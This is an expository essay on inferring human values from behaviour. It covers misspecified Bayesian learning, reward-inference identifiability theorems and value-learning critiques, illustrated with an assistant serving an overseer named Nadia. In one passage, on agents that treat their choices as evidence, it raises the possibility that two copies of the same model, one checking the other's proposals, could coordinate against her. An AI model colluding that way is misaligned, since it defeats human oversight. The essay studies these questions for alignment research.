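### Sharing an oracle with a person

Kosoy objects to this solution because there are many reflective oracles, and every agent has to use the same one. Someone must in effect have coordinated the agents' designs beforehand.

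The late supplier example shows why it matters whether Nadia and the assistant share an oracle. "Nadia calls and the assistant doesn't" is a consistent forecast, and so is the reverse, so a reflective oracle can settle on either one. If they share an oracle, exactly one of them calls. But if Nadia's oracle forecasts that she will call and the assistant's forecasts that it will, both call. Both oracles are consistent, yet Nadia and the assistant are wrong about each other.

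Nadia has no oracle, let alone the same one as the assistant. Wyeth and colleagues concede that the assumption is hard to justify for humans, but they speculate that members of a common culture might share something like an oracle. That may be right for conventions such as which side of a corridor to walk on, but it seems doubtful for a person's beliefs about why a new kind of machine is proposing something.

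Meulemans and colleagues' agents predict their own actions along with everything else, instead of treating themselves as separate from the world. Their version of the oracle directly gives the forecasts of one universal predictor, which accounts for the fact that agents in the world use it too. All of these agents must have the same prior, so Nadia would have to share the assistant's initial beliefs about everything. Reflective oracles are less demanding because they allow priors to differ. Meulemans and colleagues' agents can also plan only a limited number of steps ahead.

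These agents can also treat their own choices as evidence about what similar agents will do. Two identical copies in a prisoner's dilemma can each reason that the other will make the same choice, and so cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues present this as a way for AI systems built on the same model to coordinate. It is much less useful for predicting a person, who isn't a copy of the AI. It could also weaken oversight. If Nadia used another copy of the same model to check the assistant's proposals, the two might coordinate against her interests.

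### An overseer who thinks a few steps ahead

The regress is endless only if both parties try to model each other exactly. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* illustrates this with an agent, Omega, that has a perfect model of a person, Bob. Bob can't also have a perfect model of Omega, because that model would contain a perfect model of Bob himself. But the argument doesn't rule out Omega having a perfect model of Bob.

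Nadia is in Bob's position. She probably thinks something like "it has been right about strikes before" and reasons no further. Her approvals then follow a rule that depends on what she has seen, and the rule doesn't contain an exact model of the assistant. Leaving aside the difficulty of finding and computing that rule, a powerful assistant could have it among its hypotheses. The theorem that a grain of truth leads to accurate predictions would then apply to the assistant, even though Nadia has no grain of truth about it. Meulemans and colleagues emphasise that the theorem doesn't need behaviour to stay the same over time, so the rule can include how Nadia learns.

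In this case the impossibility results matter less than they first appear to, since they concern players who must all predict one another. The assistant does need to know how far ahead Nadia thinks. Economists call reasoning that stops after a set number of steps level-k reasoning. If Nadia stops at step 1 of the flight example, she approves every proposal, and if she gets to step 3, she refuses every one. An assistant that mistakes one case for the other will predict the opposite of what she does. As Meulemans and colleagues point out, working through more steps adds computation but no new information. The assistant can find out where Nadia stops only by observing her, and her stopping point may change as she gets to know the assistant.

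Past data can therefore mislead an assistant when its own behaviour changes. Suppose that over 50 trips it proposes a refundable ticket only after a strike notice, which happens ten times, and Nadia approves all ten. If it assumes that she approves such tickets at some fixed rate, and considers all rates equally likely at the start, it now expects her to approve the next one with probability 11/12, or about 92%. So it starts proposing one for every trip, even though she gave those approvals when it proposed them only after strike notices. She soon notices that four out of five were a waste of money and begins to refuse.

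The assistant also has to interpret those refusals. She cares about the money as much as before, but she has stopped believing the assistant. If it assumes she still takes each proposal as a sign of a strike, it will wrongly conclude that she wouldn't pay €60 to avoid losing €200.

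## What a learner concludes when the truth is outside its class

An assistant that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule divides all its probability among the descriptions of its overseer that it can consider, even when every one of them is false. The rule compares these descriptions only with each other, so the least bad one can end up with nearly all the probability even if it fits badly.

### The nearest candidate

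Suppose the assistant considers only three possibilities, that Nadia has soup with probability 80%, 50% or 20%, and the true figure is 60%. In a typical 100 lunches she has soup 60 times. That record is about 4,700 times as likely under the 50% candidate as under the 80% candidate, and it is even less likely under the 20% candidate. If the assistant started with equal odds, it is now more than 99.9% sure of the false conclusion that Nadia has soup half the time.

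KL divergence measures how badly a candidate predicts. If the options $c$ really have probabilities $p(c)$ and the candidate gives them probabilities $q(c)$, its divergence from the truth is

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_c p(c)\,\ln\frac{p(c)}{q(c)}$$

For Nadia's lunches this comes to 0.020 for the 50% candidate, 0.105 for the 80% candidate and 0.382 for the 20% candidate. The gap between the first two is about 0.085, so on average each lunch multiplies the odds in favour of the 50% candidate over the 80% candidate by $e^{0.085}$, or about 1.09. Even with a smaller gap, these odds would grow without limit as the number of lunches increased.

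Kleijn and van der Vaart prove a general version of this result in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* (2012), for candidates that vary smoothly with a finite set of numbers. The observations must be independent draws from one fixed distribution, and one candidate must be strictly nearest to that distribution. The prior must give some weight to the candidates around the nearest one, and the data must be able to distinguish it from distant ones. The learner's beliefs then narrow to a bell curve around the nearest candidate. Their earlier paper, *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, extends the convergence to classes that no finite set of numbers can describe. Maximum likelihood, which picks the candidate that makes the data most probable, also converges to the nearest candidate, and so does any other procedure based on the model, according to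 *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020).

If two candidates are equally near the truth, beliefs may never settle. *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) showed that beliefs concentrate on a set that can contain more than one candidate, and need not converge within it. Suppose Nadia has soup for lunch exactly half the time and salad otherwise, and the assistant considers only 80% and 20% as the chance of soup. Each soup multiplies the odds on 80% by 4, and each salad divides them by 4. In more than a third of cases, one dish is at least ten ahead after 100 lunches, and the assistant then favors one candidate by at least a million to one, though both are equally far from the truth. Over a longer period it will become just as sure of the other candidate, and then switch back.

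Even when a single candidate in the class is closest to the truth, the learner can be too confident or not confident enough. In Kleijn and van der Vaart's example, the learner assumes that measurements scatter around an unknown average with a standard deviation of 1. With enough data, it estimates the average correctly. But if the standard deviation is really 5, an interval that the learner considers 95% certain to contain the average contains it only about 30% of the time. If it is really 0.2, the interval nearly always contains the average.

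Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, notes that a poor prior matters less as observations accumulate, whereas the effect of a wrong model generally remains. He also points out that which candidate is "nearest" depends on the measure of distance. KL divergence penalises a candidate very heavily if something it treated as almost impossible then happens, so a single odd observation can change the conclusion. If Nadia once presses the wrong button and gets salad, the probability of the hypothesis that she always has soup drops to zero, even if it was right about her tastes. Statisticians have developed updating rules that use other measures of distance, many of which give less weight to outliers. When no candidate is true, these rules generally settle on different candidates from the one Bayes' rule picks, even with the same data.

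### Two coin sequences

People's choices are rarely independent draws from one fixed distribution, and whether the nearest candidate is still useful then depends on how they vary. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* compares two sequences of coin flips. The learner assumes that each flip is independent and lands heads with some fixed probability, and it starts with every probability equally likely. After $h$ heads in $n$ flips, it expects heads next with probability

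$$\frac{h+1}{n+2}$$

In one sequence, heads and tails strictly alternate. The learner's forecast converges to 50%, the nearest candidate, and the post calls this a reasonable approximation. It is reasonable for some purposes. If Nadia alternated soup and salad, the assistant could stock the right amount of each for a month, but it would order the wrong lunch half the time, even though a much simpler learner could predict every lunch.

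The other sequence has one head, then two tails, four heads, eight tails, and so on, with the run length always doubling. After ten runs the learner has seen 1,023 flips, of which 341 were heads. It is confident that the coin lands heads about a third of the time, give or take three percentage points. The next 1,024 flips are all heads, which makes it confident that the figure is two thirds. Then come 2,048 tails. In each run it expects the wrong side for about the first third of the flips, so the stretch of wrong predictions also doubles each time. The share of heads never settles, so no candidate stays nearest.

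The learner also starts out certain that it will never meet such a sequence, because the share of heads settles under every one of its candidates. Zaffora Blando (2024), in *Pride and Probability*, explains that this is a general feature of theorems on Bayesian convergence to the truth. The theorems establish that a learner is certain of its own eventual success, by its own probabilities, but they don't guarantee that it will succeed. An assistant can therefore be sure that it will come to understand its overseer, but its certainty is not evidence that it will.

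### When Bayesian learning misses the best candidate

Convergence can also fail when the observations are independent draws from one distribution. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) gives examples in which it fails even though the prior gives weight to the candidates around the one nearest the truth.

Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found that this can happen in ordinary curve fitting. In their simplest case the true curve is a flat line at zero. The candidates are polynomials up to degree 50, including the flat line, which has a substantial share of the prior. A coin flip decides whether each point is scattered around the line or is an "easy" point that lies exactly on it. Every candidate assumes that the noise is equally large everywhere, so every candidate is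 false.

The easy points are perfectly accurate, but including them spoils the fit. After 100 points, about half of them easy, the learner's curve swings up and down instead of lying flat, while a learner that sees only the noisy half does well. This is probably partly because a wavy curve can pass closer to the noisy points, which implies less noise overall and so makes the easy points much more probable.

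In the main experiments, the learner chose among up to 50 or 100 explanatory variables, of which only four mattered. As the data grew, its beliefs moved to candidates with more and more variables, and it overestimated how accurate its predictions were. It eventually recovered, but needed much more data with 100 variables than with 50. Grünwald and van Ommen take this as a strong sign, though not a proof, that it would never recover with infinitely many variables. When the noise was equal everywhere, as the learner assumed, the extra variables did no harm. So a designer who adds more complicated candidates for fear that none is true can make matters worse if the truth is still missing. Grünwald and van Ommen chose their data to cause trouble, and they leave open how often real data do the same.

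Grünwald and Langford had already proved, in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, that permanent failure is possible in a more artificial problem. The learner has infinitely many rules for sorting examples into two classes. The best rule errs on 20% of examples, but the learner can go on erring on nearly 36% however much data it sees. The other rules are all worse, but they err only on hard examples, and there are so many of them that one has always been right every time by luck. The learner trusts that record because it assumes a rule is equally likely to err on any example.

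A reward learner that assigns an overseer the same $\beta$ for all her decisions makes a similar assumption, which fails if she is careful about some and careless about others. Neither paper tested reward inference, so it is unclear how much this matters there.

Grünwald and van Ommen's repair is to make the learner update more slowly. Their method raises the probability of the data to a power $w$, the learning rate:

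$$P_w(r \mid c) \propto P(c \mid r)^w\, P(r)$$

Setting $w = 1$ gives Bayes' rule, and at $w = 0$ the learner never learns. The method sets $w$ to the value at which a candidate drawn at random from the learner's current beliefs would, on average, have best predicted each new observation. For the curve with 50 degrees, this gave a $w$ of about 0.4, and the learner's curve was then close to flat. Across the experiments, the method did far better than Bayes' rule when the model was wrong and only slightly worse when it was right.

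### A preselected drink

Slower updating helps a learner find the nearest candidate. It doesn't help when the nearest candidate is itself wrong about what the person wants.

Suppose the canteen's ordering app preselects coffee, and switching to tea takes an extra tap. Nadia slightly prefers tea, so the value of coffee to her minus the value of tea is −0.5. But she usually orders while thinking about something else, and she ends up with coffee 90% of the time. The assistant assumes Boltzmann rationality with $\beta = 1$ and knows nothing about the preselection. It looks for the value difference $d$ that explains what she does:

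$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}} = 0.9 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d = \ln\frac{0.9}{0.1} \approx 2.2$$

It concludes that she prefers coffee, and by a wide margin. The standard error of this estimate, which indicates how far chance could have moved it, is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n \times 0.9 \times 0.1}}$$

for $n$ choices. After 100 lunches it is 0.33, so the assistant's 95% interval runs from about 1.5 to 2.9. After 10,000 lunches, or about 40 years of working days, it is 0.03, and the interval runs from about 2.1 to 2.3. The true value of −0.5 was 8 standard errors away after 100 lunches and is now about 80 away.

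A learning rate of 0.01 would make the 10,000 lunches count as 100, which would return the standard error to 0.33 but leave the estimate at +2.2. Jewson makes the general point that rescaling the weight of the data changes how confident the learner is, but not which candidate it is learning about.

As with the soup counter next to the door, the assistant predicts her choices correctly and goes wrong only in reading them as a preference. Its standard error is an honest statement of how well it knows her behaviour with this app. (An assistant that also considered a pull towards whatever is preselected could not separate that pull from her preference with these data, since any mix that adds up to 2.2 fits equally well.)

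Suppose the app preselects tea on some days, and assume that preselection adds 2.7 to the value of whichever drink has it, which is what it takes to turn −0.5 into 2.2. On the tea days Nadia then has coffee only about 4% of the time. If the app preselects each drink on half the days, she has coffee on 47% of days, and the assistant, which still ignores the preselection, infers −0.12. That has the right sign but only a quarter of the right size. If coffee is preselected on 60% of days, the assistant infers +0.22. The sign flips when the share of days with coffee preselected passes about 54%. Nadia's tastes are the same in every case, but the assistant's conclusion about them depends on how often the canteen chooses to preselect coffee.

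Steinhardt's *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* illustrates the same problem by fitting a straight line to points on a curve. The best line depends on which part of the curve the points come from, and collecting more points from that part won't make the line fit elsewhere.

### Good predictions and wrong values

Steinhardt's explanation is that learning algorithms optimise their predictions of what they observe, and nobody observes a person's values. Values enter the model as a hidden variable between the situation and the choice. Labelling that variable "utility" does not make it match what the person wants.

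Steinhardt imagines a learner that infers shoppers' tastes in drinks without knowing the weather, when people prefer cold drinks on warm days. The learner might attribute the preference to something else that varies with temperature. It might become less sure of what people like, or infer that they care less about which drink they get than they really do and explain the variation in their choices as random error. Steinhardt expects a mixture of these in practice. He adds that economists face the same problem, with more at stake, when they infer how much bidders in timber auctions value the timber to predict how they would bid under different rules.

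Steinhardt and Evans list other ways this can happen in reward inference. If the learner wrongly assumes that a person could have done something, it may infer that they strongly wanted not to do it. Someone who takes a drug widely known not to work may believe that it works, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want a side effect, and each explanation implies different preferences. Someone who keeps forgetting passwords may appear to enjoy resetting them. If a pilot hits back by reflex when attacked, the learner has to judge whether the reflex shows what he values, but it never observes the mental processes that would settle this.

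In their most worrying case, better predictions favour the wrong values. A person spends 99 days on boring work to achieve something important on day 100. A learner that thinks she enjoys boring work predicts her correctly on 99% of the days. A learner that knows her goal could be right every day, but if it is slightly wrong about how the work leads to the goal, its accuracy may fall below 99%. In that case, picking the more accurate learner means picking the one that is wrong about what she wants. The mistake becomes visible when a shortcut to the goal appears, because the learner expects her to carry on with the boring work.

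One could reply that more detailed observation would reveal a student's motive, since people who study for an exam study differently from people who enjoy it. Steinhardt and Evans think this is reasonable but not reassuring, because the model that predicts best may not be the one that captures the real structure. Linguists hold that sentences have a tree structure, for example, yet language models that ignored the trees predicted the next word better than models built around them. Steinhardt and Evans suggest giving more weight to the predictions that bear most closely on the person's goals, which requires some idea of what those goals are.

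A commenter on Steinhardt's post objects that a capable AI wouldn't keep fitting a straight line to an obvious curve, but would try other shapes until one fitted. The objection is good when the misfit shows up in the data, as it would if the app sometimes preselected tea. But when the app preselects coffee every day, the assistant's forecasts have no misfit that could prompt it to look for another explanation.

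Steinhardt proposes judging a model by its predictions across many situations that could have arisen, as well as the one that did. He concedes that it is unclear how to train a system this way, because nobody observes the situations that didn't arise. In the canteen, someone could create such a situation by having the app preselect tea for a month. The assistant would predict that Nadia has coffee 90% of the time, but she would have it about 4% of the time. This test would still not catch the mistake about Bob, the smoker.

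## Why perfect prediction of behaviour still leaves values undetermined

Suppose the assistant has a correct table of what Nadia would do in every situation she could meet, and unlimited computing power to study it. It would still have to infer what she wants. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, calls finding any reasonable approximation to this the "easy goal inference problem". He thinks the problem is wide open, even for a person making fairly simple decisions in a toy world.

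With the table alone, the assistant can do what Nadia would do. To get her more of what she wants than she would get herself, it has to know which of her choices are mistakes. An ordinary learning algorithm can't learn this, because it scores models only by their predictions.

Christiano accepts that a simple model of error is good enough for a narrow task such as driving from one place to another, but doubts it would work for designing a city or running a company. He isn't confident that cognitive science will help either. If there is a principled answer to what the human brain optimises, he thinks it is probably something like reproductive success, which is not what value learning is meant to find.

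### Five explanations for the same drinks

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, formalise this difficulty as a theorem. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, a behavioural model that the learner has to infer along with $R$. A pair $(p, R)$ fits the person if $p(R) = \pi$, where $\pi$ is the person's actual policy.

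In the drinks app example, suppose Nadia is perfectly predictable. She takes whichever drink the app preselects, and if it preselects nothing, she takes tea. The natural explanation is that she slightly prefers tea but doesn't bother to change a preselection. The table lists this explanation and four others that fit her choices exactly, along with what an assistant would order for her if it believed each one.

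| Planner | Reward function | Order when the app preselects coffee | Order when it preselects nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the preselected drink, or the better one if there is none | Tea slightly above coffee | Tea | Tea |
| Takes the preselected drink, or the worse one if there is none | Coffee slightly above tea | Coffee | Coffee |
| Always picks the best option | 1 for whatever she takes, 0 for the other drink | Coffee | Tea |
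| Always picks the worst option | −1 for whatever she takes, 0 for the other drink | Tea | Coffee |
| Ignores the reward function and does what Nadia does | 0 for everything | Either | Either |

Every possible combination of orders is best under at least one of these explanations. Every reward function fits Nadia, because each can be paired with the planner that ignores it. Observing her more can't help, since the assistant already knows what she would do in every situation.

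The assistant can't guarantee low regret by acting cautiously either. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues: whatever policy an agent follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret possible. Suppose each drink is worth between −1 and 1 to Nadia. If the assistant orders coffee when coffee is worth −1 to her and tea is worth 1, its regret is 2, the maximum. Flipping a coin lowers its worst-case expected regret to 1, and no policy can lower it further.

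### Why the simplest explanation is no better

"She always does what she hates most" sounds like a contrived theory, and scientists usually prefer the simplest theory that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Their argument has three steps:

1. Anyone who has a program for a pair that fits Nadia can turn it into a program for her policy by adding a short instruction to apply the planner to the reward function. So no pair that fits can be much simpler than her policy.
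2. Anyone who has a program for her policy can turn it into any of the last three pairs in the table with a few short instructions, such as "give 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else" and "pick the highest".
3. So those three pairs are about as simple as any pair that fits can be.

The intended explanation could therefore be simpler than these three by a few lines of code at most. It is also hardly any simpler than its own reversal in the second row, because adding two minus signs turns one into the other.

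The result assumes a reasonable programming language. Someone could design a language in which a single character stands for the intended pair, but they would already have to know the pair.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the intended explanation is much more complex than the degenerate ones. They can't prove this because nobody has formally defined a reasonable explanation, but they give some evidence. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person's values and biases would have to state the size of every such effect. People also disagree about what counts as a bias. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found in 1974 that people disagreed about the rational choice in a well-known puzzle about gambles, and that some changed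 their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. An explanation of Nadia's behaviour would therefore also contain information about whoever judged it reasonable.

Simplicity still doesn't determine the values if it takes into account a program's running time as well as its length. Limiting the complexity of the planner alone or the reward function alone doesn't help either, since each of the three degenerate pairs has one very simple half. Requiring both halves to be about equally complex would exclude these three pairs, but not mixtures that use one of them in some situations and another in the rest.

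### The assumption that has to come from somewhere else

According to Armstrong and Mindermann, the learner needs a *normative assumption*, an assumption about which reward functions are likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. The learner can't deduce this assumption from behaviour. One example is that people usually get what they want when the choice is simple and they are paying attention. People judge each other's preferences all the time and often agree, so they must already share assumptions of this kind.

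Looking inside the person's head may help determine what they value. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice has a very strong hand at poker, and Bob can beat her only with one unlikely pair of cards. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and be relying on the odds. Or she may be attracted to Bob, think from his manner that he has the winning cards, and hope to flatter him by losing. Her action is the same in both cases, but the calculation behind it differs. Someone who could read her calculation could tell which motive she had, provided they knew what each part of it stood for.

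Even a complete description of an agent's mechanism may not determine its values. Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* describes an agent that keeps pressing one button until an outsider presses a switch, and then presses a second button instead. The switch may have overridden the agent's love of the first button, as brain surgery might. It may have freed the agent to press the button it had always preferred. Or it may have changed which button the agent enjoys. All three accounts fit a complete description of how the agent works.

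A commenter on Armstrong's post objected that a few obvious assumptions would narrow down a person's values considerably. He had picked up a kitchen knife that morning and made a sandwich instead of stabbing himself, which is enough to reject any theory that he always does what he hates. Armstrong replied that excluding a few absurd theories is easy, but a huge number of others remain, many of them simpler than the right one. The commenter answered that such a test excludes large numbers of bad theories at once, so the remaining ones should be much less harmful on average.

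The commenter is right that the theorem doesn't rule out value learning, and Armstrong said he wanted to make it work. But assumptions that seem obvious can be wrong in ways that matter. Another commenter suggested assuming that people's behaviour is much better than random at getting them what they want. A third asked what would happen if people were unknowingly making a terrible future more likely. A learner that used the second commenter's assumption might conclude that people wanted that future.

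### Ambiguity that does no harm

A wrong model of human behaviour causes errors of its own. Even if the designer's model is right, several reward functions can still fit the same behaviour, though the ambiguity is much milder. Skalse and Abate work out exactly how much ambiguity remains under Boltzmann rationality.

Part of it comes from *potential shaping*. Let $R_1(s, a, s')$ be the reward for taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and ending up in situation $s'$. Assume exponential discounting, under which a reward $t$ steps away counts for $\gamma^t$ of its value. Choose any number $\Phi(s)$ for each situation and define

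$$R_2(s,a,s') = R_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Suppose soup is worth 5 to Nadia, salad is worth 4, and walking to the canteen is worth nothing. With no discounting ($\gamma = 1$), set $\Phi$ to 3 in the canteen and 0 elsewhere. Under the new reward function she gets 3 for arriving, then 2 for soup or 1 for salad, and loses 3 if she leaves without eating. The totals are still 5, 4 and 0. The assistant can't tell whether she enjoys arriving or only enjoys lunch, but it doesn't need to, because both reward functions rank her plans in the same order.

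Chance also leaves values undetermined. If the soup of the day is equally likely to be tomato or leek, and Nadia can't choose, her behaviour reveals only the average value she places on the two. A value of 6 for tomato and 2 for leek fits her behaviour as well as the reverse. Skalse and Abate call this *S′-redistribution*.

Two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by potential shaping, S′-redistribution and multiplication by a positive number. Under Boltzmann rationality with a known $\beta$, behaviour determines the reward function up to potential shaping and S′-redistribution, so a learner with the right model and enough data gets the ranking right. If the learner doesn't know $\beta$, it can't tell a person with stronger preferences from a more careful chooser. It still gets the ranking right, because this leaves only the scale of the rewards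 undetermined and positive scaling doesn't change the ranking.

This guarantee holds only while the environment stays the same. If the canteen starts letting people choose between tomato and leek, the assistant has no basis for deciding which to order.

A person who never errs reveals less about their preferences than one who sometimes does. If Nadia always takes soup, the assistant learns that she likes soup at least as much as the other options, but not whether she would prefer salad or a sandwich when the soup runs out. If she were Boltzmann-rational, choosing better options more often but not always, the assistant could infer this from how often she took each of the other two.

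### A gym membership

People often don't discount exponentially. Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward $t$ steps away counts for $1/(1+kt)$ of its value, where $k$ is a positive constant. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, illustrate what this does with $k = 1$ and a gym. Buying a membership costs 1, exercising costs 16, and the benefits that follow are worth 30. Before she buys, the whole plan is worth

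$$-1 - \frac{16}{2} + \frac{30}{3} = 1$$

to the customer, so it beats staying at home, which is worth 0. Once she is at the gym, exercising is worth $-16 + 30/2 = -1$, and she would rather go home. Exponential discounting is the only kind that never produces reversals like this.

A learner therefore also has to know how the person deals with her preference reversals. Skalse and Abate define three types. A resolute person sticks to the original plan and exercises. A naïve person buys the membership, expecting to use it, and then goes home. A sophisticated person foresees that she won't go and doesn't buy it.

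Suppose the learner knows that the customer is naïve, with some Boltzmann noise, and knows how she discounts. With $\beta = 1$, she buys the membership 73% of the time and, once at the gym, exercises 27% of the time. Another customer, who gets 1 from owning a membership, loses 1 by exercising, and doesn't care about the benefits, would buy and exercise with exactly the same probabilities. But if we add up the rewards without discounting, the original customer's best plan is to exercise, for a total of 13, while the other's is to buy the membership and not exercise. An assistant trying to help with the long-run plan would not know which to encourage. It could find out by offering the benefits without the exercise, since only the original customer would care about them, but that would change the environment.

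Skalse and Abate prove that this problem arises in nearly every environment in which each episode eventually ends, unless the exponential rate happens to match how the person discounts the first step of delay. For any true reward function, there is another that produces identical behaviour but has a different best policy under exponential discounting. This holds for all three types of person, even with unlimited data. The theorem doesn't establish how often a particular algorithm would choose the wrong reward function, or how much worse the resulting policy would be.

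### Kosoy's measure of agency

Kosoy accepts that we can always explain behaviour with a utility function over whole histories that rewards exactly that behaviour, but she denies that this makes it impossible to infer values from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann consider how simple a planner and reward function are together, whereas Kosoy considers how hard it would be to score as well as the person does on a given utility function, and how complicated that function is.

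In the version where the person's prior beliefs are known, her measure for a policy $\pi$ is

$$g_0(\pi) = \sup_U \left( \min_{\pi' \text{ does at least as well as } \pi \text{ by } U} K(\pi') - K(U) \right)$$

Here $K$ is Kolmogorov complexity, and sup means the highest value that any choice of $U$ can reach or approach. The best candidates for the person's utility function are those that come closest to this value.

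Suppose Nadia's policy takes 60,000 bits to write down. If a utility function takes 1,000 bits, and the simplest policy that does as well by it as hers takes 50,000, the function scores 50,000 − 1,000 = 49,000. The function that rewards doing exactly what Nadia does takes about 60,000 bits, and her own 60,000-bit policy satisfies it, so it scores about zero at best. A function that is 0 for everything also scores about zero, since any trivial policy does as well. The function under which she always does the worst possible thing scores far below zero. The measure therefore rules out all three degenerate explanations, which a preference for simplicity could not do.

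The measure also rests on a normative assumption, that people are good at pursuing goals that are simple to state. A commenter on Armstrong's post proposed a similar rule and then noticed that it tends to pick out simple instrumental goals. For a person, these might be money or survival instead of whatever she wants them for.

The formula also does not count computing time. A program that searches every possible plan is short, so with unlimited time it could match a person's success at almost any goal using few extra bits. Nadia's 49,000 would then shrink to almost nothing. Kosoy accepts a version of this objection and regards the formula as a toy model. A realistic version would count computing time as well as program length.

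Kosoy expects the inferred utility function to be stable only for systems that score very high, because there is no natural way to assign a utility function to a rock. She conjectured that the function is essentially unique for an optimal policy, meaning that if one policy is optimal for two computable utility functions, then around any given history each function is a rescaled and shifted copy of the other. A reader asked whether a small change far from anything the policy does would break this. In Go, for example, lowering the value of a strange position from −1 to −1.01 shouldn't change the winning strategy. Kosoy agreed that the conjecture was false as stated, because setting the utility to zero after some action that the policy never takes leaves the policy optimal. She has suggested repairs, but none has a proof.

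Kosoy points out a problem that would remain even if the conjecture were repaired. The measure can presumably identify a person's utility function exactly only if that person already pursues it perfectly, in which case an AI can't do better. For anyone less capable, errors in the inferred function might cancel out what the AI gains by pursuing it more effectively. Her alignment proposal, which builds on the measure, tries to overcome this by giving the AI more computing power than the person.

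### Whether people have values to find

Some critics object that people have no utility function, because experiments show them behaving irrationally. Kosoy suspects that much of that research would not replicate. She also replies that people change irrational behaviour once they learn that it is irrational, at least when the stakes justify the effort. This suggests that the behaviour was a mistake in pursuing their values rather than a reflection of those values.

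That is good evidence that people distinguish their values from their mistakes, but weaker evidence that there is one correct way to distinguish them, because participants in Slovic and Tversky's experiment disagreed about which choice was the mistake.

Kosoy also argues that asking whether an AI is aligned, good or safe makes sense only if we assume that people have more or less well-defined values. She compares this to the sun's centre of mass, which astronomers use without trouble even though nobody can say exactly which particles belong to the sun. Her argument is a strong reply to anyone who wants aligned AI but denies that people have values. It helps less in choosing between two reward functions that fit the same person, because astronomers' estimates of the sun's centre differ very little, while the two gym customers want opposite things.

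The gym customer is also hard to treat as a single agent, because they rank the same plans differently at home and at the gym. Kosoy accepts that the theory may need extending to cover people whose preferences change over time, but she prefers to start with the simplest model. She thinks a person's earlier and later selves may even turn out to cooperate so well that they act as one agent, though this does not happen with the customer who buys a membership and then goes home.

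## Theorems on how wrong a reward becomes when the human model is wrong

No model of a person is exact, so a designer needs to know whether a slightly wrong model of human behaviour leads to a slightly wrong reward function or a badly wrong one. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that under certain conditions the squared error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that with the usual models an arbitrarily small mistake about the person can leave the learner with a reward function that ranks plans very wrongly. Both results can be true because the two papers measure the error differently and let the learner choose from different sets of reward functions.

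### A tiny departure that ruins the estimate

Hong and colleagues represent a reward function as a list of numbers, $\theta$, such as the value of each dish in a canteen. The learner picks the $\theta$ that makes the person's observed choices most probable under its behavioural model. The error in the reward is the squared distance between the learner's $\theta$ and the true one. The error in the model is the KL divergence between how the person acts and how the model predicts she would act given her true reward function.

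Their negative theorem applies when actions vary continuously, as with a dial. However small a KL divergence we allow between the human model and the person, there is a person who stays within that limit in every situation but whose behaviour leads the learner to a squared error of more than half the largest possible.

For example, suppose Nadia sets the lights in her office with a dial that runs from 0 to 100. The assistant assumes that her settings follow a bell curve around the one she likes best, with a standard deviation of 2. She likes 10 best, and her real settings follow the assumed curve except in a sliver at 90, one millionth of a unit wide, where the probability density is a little higher than at the top of the curve. The KL divergence between her behaviour and the model is only about 0.0002. But if the only setting the assistant has seen is 90, it concludes that she likes 90 best.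 The squared error is 6,400 out of a possible 10,000.

Nadia will land in that sliver about once in five million tries. Hong and colleagues tried to exclude such unlikely observations by requiring that every observed action be the one with the highest probability density, but the sliver meets this requirement despite being so narrow. They accept that the theorem's worst case arises only if someone designs the person around the data, and they think such cases are unlikely.

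The construction also needs a continuous range of choices. Suppose Nadia chooses between two drinks and slightly prefers tea, so the model gives coffee a probability of 38%. Coffee can become her most likely choice only if she takes it at least half the time. That requires a KL divergence of at least 0.03, so a tiny departure from the model can't mislead in this way.

### When the error shrinks with the model's error

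The positive theorem of Hong and colleagues gives an upper limit on the expected squared error:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\, D\big(\pi^*(\cdot \mid s; \theta^*)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot \mid s; \theta^*)\big)$$

Here $\theta^*$ is the true list of numbers and $\tilde\theta$ is the learner's. The person's real behaviour is $\pi^*$, and the assumed model is $\tilde\pi$. The right side contains the KL divergence averaged over the situations $s$ that the person gets into. Halving this average halves the upper bound on the squared error.

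The constant $c$ comes from the theorem's main condition, *strong log-concavity*. If we plot the logarithm of an action's probability against a reward parameter, the curve must bend downwards everywhere, at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature $c$. Once such a curve starts to fall, it can't rise again.

The paper's intuition is that if someone already prefers chocolate ice cream to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding will never make them prefer vanilla. Many kinds of behaviour seem to have this property, but the paper gives a counterexample. On a three-by-three grid, going up from the centre is worth the larger of $\theta$ and $10 - \theta$. Going up is the best move if $\theta$ is at most 4 or at least 6, but not in between.

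The same thing would happen in Nadia's case if one counter served both soup and salad, another served sandwiches, and the assistant only saw which counter she went to. Going to the first counter could mean that she loves soup or loves salad. A moderate liking for both would explain her choice worse than either extreme, so the curve falls and then rises.

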